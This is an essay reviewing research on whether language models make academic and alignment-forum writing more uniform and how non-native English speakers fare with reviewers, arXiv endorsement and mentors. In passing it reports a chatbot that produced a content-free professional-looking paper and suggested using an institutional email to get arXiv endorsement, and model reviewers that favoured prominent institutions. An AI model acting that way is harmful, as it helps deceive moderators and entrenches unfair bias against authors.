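Bekkerman and colleagues tested 14,484 words and found that 1,066 of them had become clearly more or less common since 2022, or had surged and then dropped. The variety of words within each paper showed no significant break. Papers could still have become more alike, because each could use a rich vocabulary that all the others share.

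The evidence on structure is thinner. Among 437,980 computer science papers, the share with an abstract, introduction, related work, conclusion and references in that order rose from 25% to 55% between 2015 and 2025. The trend began long before ChatGPT, and Bekkerman and colleagues found no sign that language models had disrupted it. It is also hard to judge an argument from headings, since two papers can have the same sections even if one relies on an experiment and the other on a thought experiment. Many forum posts have none of these sections.

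Essay experiments come closer to measuring the structure of arguments. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* cites one in which people's argumentative essays became less varied when they wrote with a model trained to follow instructions. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's essays did. That result compares people with a model, not people writing with and without help. Neither result separates how an argument is organised from what it claims.

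### Whether models give everyone the same ideas

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 requests with many possible good answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They collected 50 answers to each request from every model. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data or have learned from text that other models wrote.

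For comparison, answers to unrelated requests score only about 0.11. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is too low, because any two metaphors about time share a topic and a format. They found that pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief, still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but it is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

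Counting the ideas avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors from 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may only be repeating a human habit. To find out, researchers need human answers to the same request. The team tried to collect some online but suspected language models had written most of them.

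When the prompt asked for startling imagery or an unusual approach, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

The material that researchers give a model may matter more. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) examined 45,000 research ideas that ten models generated on machine learning topics. Ideas based on the same set of papers were more alike than ideas generated without papers, but using different sets could widen the range of ideas. The author in Recife might therefore get more unusual suggestions by giving the model Brazilian work that few others have read.

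### Repetition in published research

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, searched more than 26,000 papers in eight fields, including machine learning, for passages that resembled recent work. They compared each year's papers with a fixed number of earlier ones, so the growth of the literature alone could not produce more matches. The share of text with a match averaged 0.43% from 2015 to 2020 and reached 1.34% in 2025, when a quarter of papers contained at least one matching passage. They then used a language model to identify matches that made essentially the same scientific claim, which yielded 155 pairs for the six years up to 2020 and 139 for 2025 alone.

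This suggests that ideas are converging too, but the language model was given only pairs that had passed the first check, which required similar embeddings and at least six shared terms. If writing tools make wording more conventional, more pairs will pass that check, including more that make the same claim, even if authors repeat each other's claims no more often than before. The total number of matches grew almost as fast, from 290 in 2015 to 1,310 in 2025. The increase began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and Doron-Arad and Mossel say they have not established the main cause.

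Bekkerman and colleagues found no similar break in the variety of topics. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since 2015 as the field focused more on deep learning, but this trend slowed slightly after 2021. Both findings can be true, because a field can cover as many topics as before while papers on each topic repeat one another more.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, since accepted by Nature) is a much larger study, covering 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Papers that used AI in the research covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than those that did not. People also cite this study as evidence that AI narrows science, but it isn't about writing help. It would count a chemist who predicts molecular structures with a neural network and writes without help as an AI user, but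 not one who does conventional experiments and has ChatGPT polish the paper.

The study leaves out computer science and mathematics, and most of the period it covers predates language models. Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing mainly to researchers applying AI where data are plentiful, a cause unrelated to English. The evidence is mixed even for AI as a research method, since *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI use with greater novelty.

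### How newcomers can raise variety

Most experiments compare people who write with and without help. In a research field, help with English can also change who takes part. Each text may then move towards the average while the literature as a whole becomes more varied, because it includes work by people who would otherwise not have published.

Suppose the texts of ten authors differ by 0.50 on average, where 0 means identical. Assistance cuts this to 0.45 but also allows five newcomers to join. Their texts differ from those of the first ten by 0.60 and from one another by 0.45.

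| Pairs of authors | Number of pairs | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the first ten | 45 | 0.45 |
| One of the first ten and a newcomer | 50 | 0.60 |
| Two newcomers | 10 | 0.45 |

The overall average is then

(45 × 0.45 + 50 × 0.60 + 10 × 0.45) / 105 ≈ 0.52.

Variety has risen from 0.50 to 0.52, even though the first ten authors now write more alike. The average would have ended up just below 0.50 with only two newcomers, or with five whose texts differed from those of the first ten by 0.55 instead of 0.60.

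In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI writing suggestions reduced the differences in writing between countries more than the differences within each country. Tools that help newcomers enter the field may therefore also remove some of what made their writing different.

To find out whether these tools remove more variety than newcomers add, researchers would have to compare authors' own drafts with the assisted versions. They would also need to know how many newcomers joined because of the help, since people who would have joined anyway don't offset the loss. They would have to compare ideas as well as texts, because a newcomer with unusual phrasing but familiar arguments also raises the average variety of the texts. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks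 and users. Such studies can't show what happens when the tools change who takes part. Even a real gain in variety could go unnoticed if readers prefer a familiar style of argument.

### Why convergence would matter to alignment

Some convergence would help alignment researchers. If everyone used "scheming" for the same behaviour, papers would be easier to translate and compare. It is riskier for ideas to converge, because researchers still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is and which safety methods could work, and experiments can't yet settle many of these disagreements.

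Agreement between researchers is also weaker evidence if they all got their view from the same model. Suppose three people check an argument, and each has a 30% chance of missing its main flaw. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they all rely only on one model's list of objections, and the model has a 30% chance of missing the flaw, the chance that all three miss it is 30%. An author who receives three favourable reviews can't tell from the agreement alone whether the reviewers worked independently.

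None of these studies reports separate results for alignment papers, and none covers the forums. The closest figures are for machine learning, where Doron-Arad and Mossel found that the share of text resembling recent work in 2025 was about three times its earlier level. In a separate check of arXiv papers on AI, that share rose from about 0.12% to 0.34%, but the pool of earlier papers also grew.

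To study alignment itself, researchers could collect forum posts on one disputed question, such as whether a model would hide its goals during training. Readers who don't know who wrote each post could record its conclusion, its main reasons and the objections it answers. Researchers could then count the distinct positions and calculate the share of posts that take the most common one. They would do better to compare assisted and unassisted posts from the same months, because new experiments also change people's minds and comparing posts from before and after 2023 would not be enough. LessWrong's marked blocks and the EA Forum's labels would help identify assisted posts, but they would miss many that a model had only corrected, as well as those whose authors used a model only for ideas.

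## Whether the disadvantage moves to argument style and connections

A reader with time for only ten of the hundred papers and posts that appear in a week needs a quick way to choose. Fluent English used to help, because writing it took skill, time or money. Now that language models let anyone produce it quickly, readers may rely more on how authors argue, where they work and who vouches for them. Researchers far from the field's main centres may lack these advantages too, and a language model can't give them professional connections.

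Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, told Singh (2025) that his son had asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, the chatbot wrote a professional-looking paper and explained how to submit it to arXiv, although nobody had given it any technical content. Ginsparg thinks reviewers unconsciously treat good prose as a sign of good work, and that with language models this "signal could be inverted".

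### Who gains when fluency stops counting

Suppose a reader expects 30% of posts by unknown authors to be good, which means odds of 3 to 7. Suppose also that two thirds of the good posts are in fluent English, but only one third of the rest are. Fluent English then doubles the odds that a post is good to 6 to 7, or 46%, and clumsy English halves them to 3 to 14, or 18%.

Once everyone uses a language model, good and bad posts are equally fluent, so the reader's estimate that a post is good returns to 30% for both kinds of author. If working at a well-known lab triples the odds, they rise from 3:7 to 9:7, or 56%, for an author who works at one. The table assumes that fluency and affiliation are independent, so their effects on the odds multiply.

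| Author | Chance of a good post while fluency counts | Chance once it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, fluent English | 46% | 30% |
| Unknown, clumsy English | 18% | 30% |
| Well-known lab, fluent English | 72% | 56% |
| Well-known lab, clumsy English | 39% | 56% |

Unknown authors who used to write clumsy English gain 12 points, so many non-native speakers are better off than before. Unknown authors who write well lose 16 points, whether they are native speakers at a small college or non-native speakers who spent ten years learning English. Good prose used to put them ahead of people at a well-known lab who wrote badly, 46% to 39%, but now they are behind, 30% to 56%.

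The affiliation triples the odds in both columns, so it has not become more informative, but good prose can no longer outweigh it. Real readers may also start to give it more weight. A reader with time for 30 posts by unknown authors used to find about 14 good ones by choosing only fluent posts. Choosing at random yields nine, so readers have a strong incentive to find another filter.

If readers start to associate polished prose with empty machine-written text, fluency could even halve the odds, and the newcomer with polished prose would be back at 18%. This would fit Kusumegi and colleagues' finding that, among papers with signs of model use, elaborate prose correlated with worse review scores.

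### How alignment forums expect people to argue

Singh considers it healthy for readers to shift from judging surface fluency to judging substance, but judging substance takes time that volunteer moderators don't have. Ginsparg says that some machine-written papers have reasonable abstracts and paragraphs, and that the missing steps only become obvious when someone tries to follow the logic. Readers in a hurry are more likely to check whether a text resembles arguments they already know.

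Alignment forums have conventions for presenting an argument. Authors usually give the conclusion first, say how confident they are and often attach a probability. *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), by Luke Muehlhauser, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, recommends opening with a summary of the main points and telling readers which considerations matter most. Many LessWrong posts start with an "epistemic status", a note on how sure the author is and how much work went into the post. Open disagreement is also normal, and an author who takes a comment that begins "I think this is wrong" as an insult may miss an invitation to discuss the idea.

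Suppose the essay from Recife on hidden goals opens with the history of the debate, works through two cases and reaches its conclusion on the last page. A forum regular might have started with, "I think a model could keep a hidden goal through current safety training (about 60%). I'm least sure that it would know when it is in training, and evidence against that would change my mind." The argument could be identical, but readers of the second version would know within ten seconds what it claims and where they might disagree.

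Native speakers have to learn these conventions too. *Academic publishing and the myth of linguistic injustice* (Hyland, 2016) makes a similar point about academic English, which is nobody's first language. However, someone who chats with alignment researchers every day will pick up the forum style without trying, while someone in Recife, for example, has to work it out from posts.

### Whether languages have their own styles of argument

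In *Cultural Thought Patterns in Inter-Cultural Education* (1966), Robert Kaplan used essays by foreign students to argue that English paragraphs develop in a straight line, while writers from other traditions circle the subject or digress. John Hinds drew a less sweeping contrast in *Reader Versus Writer Responsibility* (1987), arguing that English readers expect the writer to make every connection clear, while Japanese readers accept doing more of that work themselves.

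Critics think these contrasts wrongly generalise from particular texts to whole cultures. Ryuko Kubota objected in *A Reevaluation of the Uniqueness of Japanese Written Discourse* (1997) that the claims about Japanese were based on too narrow a range of writing. Kaplan's students were also writing in a second language, so some of their digressions may have come from inexperience.

Studies of research papers have found smaller differences. Hyland cites one in which British medical researchers hedged more and wrote more impersonally than Sudanese ones. In another, Chinese papers in educational psychology had introductions with a simpler structure than those of English papers. Both studies used published papers, so these differences had not prevented publication.

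Group averages are also a poor guide to how a particular author writes. A Brazilian who has read LessWrong every day for three years probably argues more like its regulars than an American historian does. The research is a good reason to tell newcomers what a forum's readers expect, but it doesn't justify assuming that an author with a Japanese name will bury the conclusion.

### Which conventions a model can supply

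A language model can easily move a conclusion to the top and explain what "epistemic status" means, but it can't determine how confident the author is. If the Portuguese essay calls something "possível" ("possible") and the author asks for a version in forum style, the model may write "60%". People use "possible" for very different probabilities, so the number is close to invented, and the author can't justify it when a commenter asks why it isn't 30%.

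Asking the model for questions works better than asking for a rewrite. For example, the author could ask, "Which three claims in this essay would a reader want a probability for? Ask me about each one and do not suggest a number." The author can then write the opening lines, perhaps in Portuguese first. If the author writes the new sentences, the restructured text also doesn't have to go in a marked block on LessWrong.

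Stated confidence needs the most care, because the language models acting as reviewers in *Style over Substance?* preferred confident papers. Forum readers expect authors to say how confident they are, but that confidence can be low, and a post can open by saying its author is about 20% confident.

A model is also less helpful for learning which objections regular readers consider answered and which they still argue about. Singh reports that arXiv moderators could once spot a weak paper at a glance because it ignored earlier work on its own claim. A newcomer who proposes simply switching off a misbehaving AI will get a similar reaction from alignment researchers, who have argued for years about whether such a system would let them. A model can list the well-known papers on shutdown, but its answer may leave out an objection from last month's comments that convinced most people. It is easiest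 to learn about that from someone who was there.

### Reviewer bias by institution and country

The best-known experiment on affiliation in computer science is *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017). For a 2017 conference on web search and data mining, two reviewers of each paper could see the authors' names and institutions and two could not. The odds that a reviewer recommended accepting a paper from a top university were 1.58 times as high when names and institutions were visible. The ratio was 1.63 for papers by famous authors and 2.10 for papers from top companies.

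These effects are smaller than the threefold increase in the example. With the university figure, the 30% would rise to 40% instead of 56%. But Tomkins and colleagues tried to exclude real differences in quality from their measure of bias, while a reader who trusts an affiliation may be partly right to do so. Reviewers who could see names also favoured top universities and companies when choosing which papers to review, which matters on a forum because every reader chooses what to open.

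*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) found a larger effect with a single finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. All reviewers read the same English text, but 23% recommended rejection when they saw only the laureate's name, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw only the little-known researcher's name.

Language models that review papers seem to share this preference. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues changed the names and institutions on economics papers and had a model evaluate them. The model favoured papers attributed to prominent institutions, renowned economists and men. Replacing a human reviewer with a model therefore doesn't remove the bias unless someone removes the names and institutions first.

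Evidence comparing authors' countries is harder to interpret. Hyland cites a study of about 15,000 submissions to the medical journal *Stroke* from 2004 to 2011, in which papers from countries where English is the native language were accepted at higher rates. The researchers could not tell whether reviewers were harsher on non-native authors or whether the papers suffered from low research funding and poor training. Hyland also cites a study in which hiding authors' identities reduced a preference for authors from the United States and Canada by 34%. Something in the submissions must have caused the remaining preference, and clumsy English is only one possible cause.

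An author's choice of topic can also count against them, and better prose won't help with that. *Language-of-Study Bias in NLP Peer Reviews* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026) examines how reviewers tend to judge a language-processing paper by which language it studies. Someone who tests whether a model's safety training holds up in Portuguese may be told that the result is too narrow, while a colleague who tests only English presents the result as one about models in general.

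The main machine learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, which should limit the effect of affiliation on acceptance. Forum readers see the author's name before they start reading. A newcomer's conceptual paper may therefore get a fairer, though slower, hearing at a conference than on a forum. It may also need peer review before arXiv's computer science section will take it, as *Attention Authors* explains.

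In philosophy, the nearest discipline to much conceptual alignment work, language and location are closely linked. Lex Academic's *Levelling the Linguistic Playing Field within Academic Philosophy* cites a 2018 study of elite journals in which 97% of citations were to work originally written in English, and about 96% of editorial board members worked mainly at universities in English-speaking countries. Many of those editors may have grown up speaking another language, so a job at such a university may matter more than being a native speaker.

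### arXiv now wants someone to vouch for newcomers

First-time authors need an endorsement before they can post on arXiv. Until 21 January 2026, an email address from a known university or research institute was usually enough to get one automatically. Singh considers these addresses a weak check, because alumni and hospital staff can have them too, and the chatbot in Ginsparg's story had recommended using one.

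New authors need an endorsement to submit mathematics papers to arXiv, according to its help page *Math Endorsement*. Endorsement may be automatic for someone who has an institutional email address and has claimed ownership of a paper that a co-author submitted. Other newcomers have to find an established arXiv author in their subject to endorse them, preferably one they know personally. arXiv suggests that graduate students ask their thesis supervisor or another professor in their department who posts there.

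Independent researchers already needed an endorser, so the change mostly affects people who have a university address but don't know anyone who posts on arXiv. A doctoral student at a large American lab can ask a colleague for an endorsement, but a student in Recife whose supervisor publishes only in Brazilian journals, and who used to have the same automatic access, now has to write to strangers.

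arXiv tells authors how to find those strangers. They can look up papers that they cite, and a link under each abstract shows which of its authors can endorse. They should not write to large numbers of people or keep asking the same one. The endorser doesn't have to check that the paper is correct, only that it belongs in the subject and that its author knows the basics.

A model can write a polite endorsement request in perfect English for anyone, so fluency no longer sets a requester apart, as expected from the example. Monperrus, a researcher who receives many such requests, reports even more of them because of generative AI. He relies on proof of identity instead of fluency, and endorses people only after three checks, the first of which is a verified LinkedIn profile. At least one astronomer refuses all requests.

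*Open Letter* (2026) is by an independent researcher who complained to arXiv that the endorsement rule puts some groups at a structural disadvantage. The letter proposes letting first-time authors submit provisionally, with arXiv staff deciding whether to accept the paper. arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions. Staff review would be fairer to people without contacts, but would add work for a site that received a record 26,000 submissions in September 2025.

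Authors who translate their papers may face an extra check. Ginsparg has been building filters to detect signs of machine-generated papers, including traces of machine translation that reveal pasted paragraphs. Singh stresses that cleaning up one's English is harmless and that the filters only flag papers for human review. The reviewer may still want some sign that the author is a real researcher, and a known co-author is the easiest sign to recognise.

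### Mentors and co-authors in safety research

One good connection can solve several of these problems. MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, pairs participants with experienced mentors. A mentor can explain which objections are out of date, co-author a first paper, endorse the next one on arXiv and recommend the participant for a job. A language model can do only part of the explaining and can't do the other three.

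There seem to be no public figures on how many AI safety jobs and fellowships go to people with a personal recommendation, or on how this differs between native and non-native speakers. Non-native speakers could plausibly have a disadvantage here that no longer shows up in their writing, since people meet future mentors at workshops, where most conversation is in fast English.

Programmes can reduce this disadvantage by giving applicants a short research task and grading the answers without names. Because a model can now produce a plausible answer, they would still need to check who did the work, most obviously by discussing it with the applicant. An interviewer who speaks slowly or accepts written answers will learn more about a non-native speaker's reasoning.

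### The dispute over "linguistic injustice"

Linguists debated whether language was the real obstacle well before ChatGPT. Hyland considers it a myth that native speakers have an unfair advantage in publishing. In his view, beginners of every background struggle with academic writing, and isolation from colleagues, funding and resources does more harm than not being a native speaker. He also fears that telling non-native authors they are at a disadvantage will demoralise them.

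Hyland points out that academics' own reports of disadvantage are mixed. More than two thirds of 600 Hong Kong academics felt disadvantaged compared with native speakers, but only about half named language as the main problem. Of 250 Swiss academics, 41% considered using English a slight disadvantage, 27% an advantage and 24% neither. Non-native speakers may also overestimate how easy writing in English is for native speakers.

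Other linguists called this dismissal "unwarranted" and "premature", according to Times Higher Education's *Linguistic bias in publishing ‘should not be dismissed’* (2016). *Is linguistic injustice a myth?* (Politzer-Ahles, Holliday and colleagues, 2016), a reply to Hyland, argued that a lack of evidence for bias was not evidence that it didn't exist, and proposed an experiment. John Flowerdew took a middle position in 2019. According to *Practitioners respond to John Flowerdew's ‘The linguistic disadvantage of scholars’* (2021), he argued that Hyland was wrong to dismiss the extra challenges of writing in another language, even if all academic writers face some of the same challenges.

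In *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020) took four abstracts on speech and language and wrote two versions of each with the same scientific content. One version was in standard academic English. To make the other, they had the text translated into Chinese and back, then edited it so that it was understandable but had errors such as "development of the tone in bilingual child". Researchers rated the scientific quality of the abstracts on a five-point scale.

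The versions in standard English had about 3.8 times the odds of a higher rating, a figure converted from the study's main estimate. It is close to the factor of four between fluent and clumsy prose in the example, but the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a factor of 14.

Only 53 people rated any of the abstracts in the experiment, and 37 of them rated all four. Because of a survey error, only two of the four abstracts ever appeared in non-standard English. One of those scored clearly better in standard English, and the other did not. Nobody checked whether readers understood both versions equally well, so some may have marked down a method they had misread. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues call the results statistically inconclusive, which is fair, but the results are still better evidence of bias than surveys of how authors feel.

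Later work has not settled the matter. In *The Linguistic Injustice Debate*, Abusalim (2023) considers the claims of injustice unsubstantiated because few studies compare how native and non-native authors write. Reguera (2025) treats the bias as real and still harmful in a journal editorial, *Linguistic bias and the hidden costs of science lost in translation*.

### What cheap language help should change

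Language models offer a partial test of the dispute because they remove much of the difference in English but mostly don't change experience or isolation. Current models are good at correcting errors like the extra articles and wrong tenses in the 2020 experiment.

| Outcome | If English itself holds authors back | If inexperience and isolation do | Evidence since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers written | Non-native authors gain more than native ones | Beginners gain about equally, whatever their first language | Likely non-native authors gained more, but first language may not be the reason |
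| Judgement of the same research | Correcting the English raises scores | Correcting the English changes little | Model reviewers showed no significant preference for native style; no good test with people |
| Gap between well-connected and isolated authors | Narrows where isolated authors also had weaker English | Stays about the same | No comparison from before and after |

The output figures are the best evidence that English was a real disadvantage, but authors with Asian names in English-speaking countries made similar gains, which weakens that evidence. Liu and colleagues found that AI-generated text spread faster among authors with fewer publications. This fits Hyland's emphasis on inexperience, but it measures use of the tools, not how much they help.

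The machine learning evidence on reviewers' judgement leans towards Hyland's view, since writing style mattered little at ICLR before ChatGPT and the language-model reviewers didn't favour native English. Neither result contradicts the 2020 experiment, whose human readers came from a field that studies language and may be quicker to notice a misused "a" or "the".

A lasting gap in acceptance would not prove Hyland right either, because reviewers who once reacted to a missing "the" could transfer the same prejudice to a foreign name or an unfamiliar university. An experiment could separate the effects of language and institution by giving reviewers the same abstract in standard or non-standard English, with a well-known institution, an unknown one or none. Repeating it every few years would show whether the institution matters more as everyone's English improves.

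Nobody has yet shown that the disadvantage moves to argument style and connections. Reviewers favoured famous institutions long before 2023, so that preference is not evidence of a move. arXiv's endorsement rule, which followed a flood of polished papers, is the clearest case of a connection replacing a weaker check, but it applies to native speakers too. The student in Recife can now write the paper in Portuguese, have a model translate it and check every sentence in a weekend, but might then spend a month looking for an endorser.
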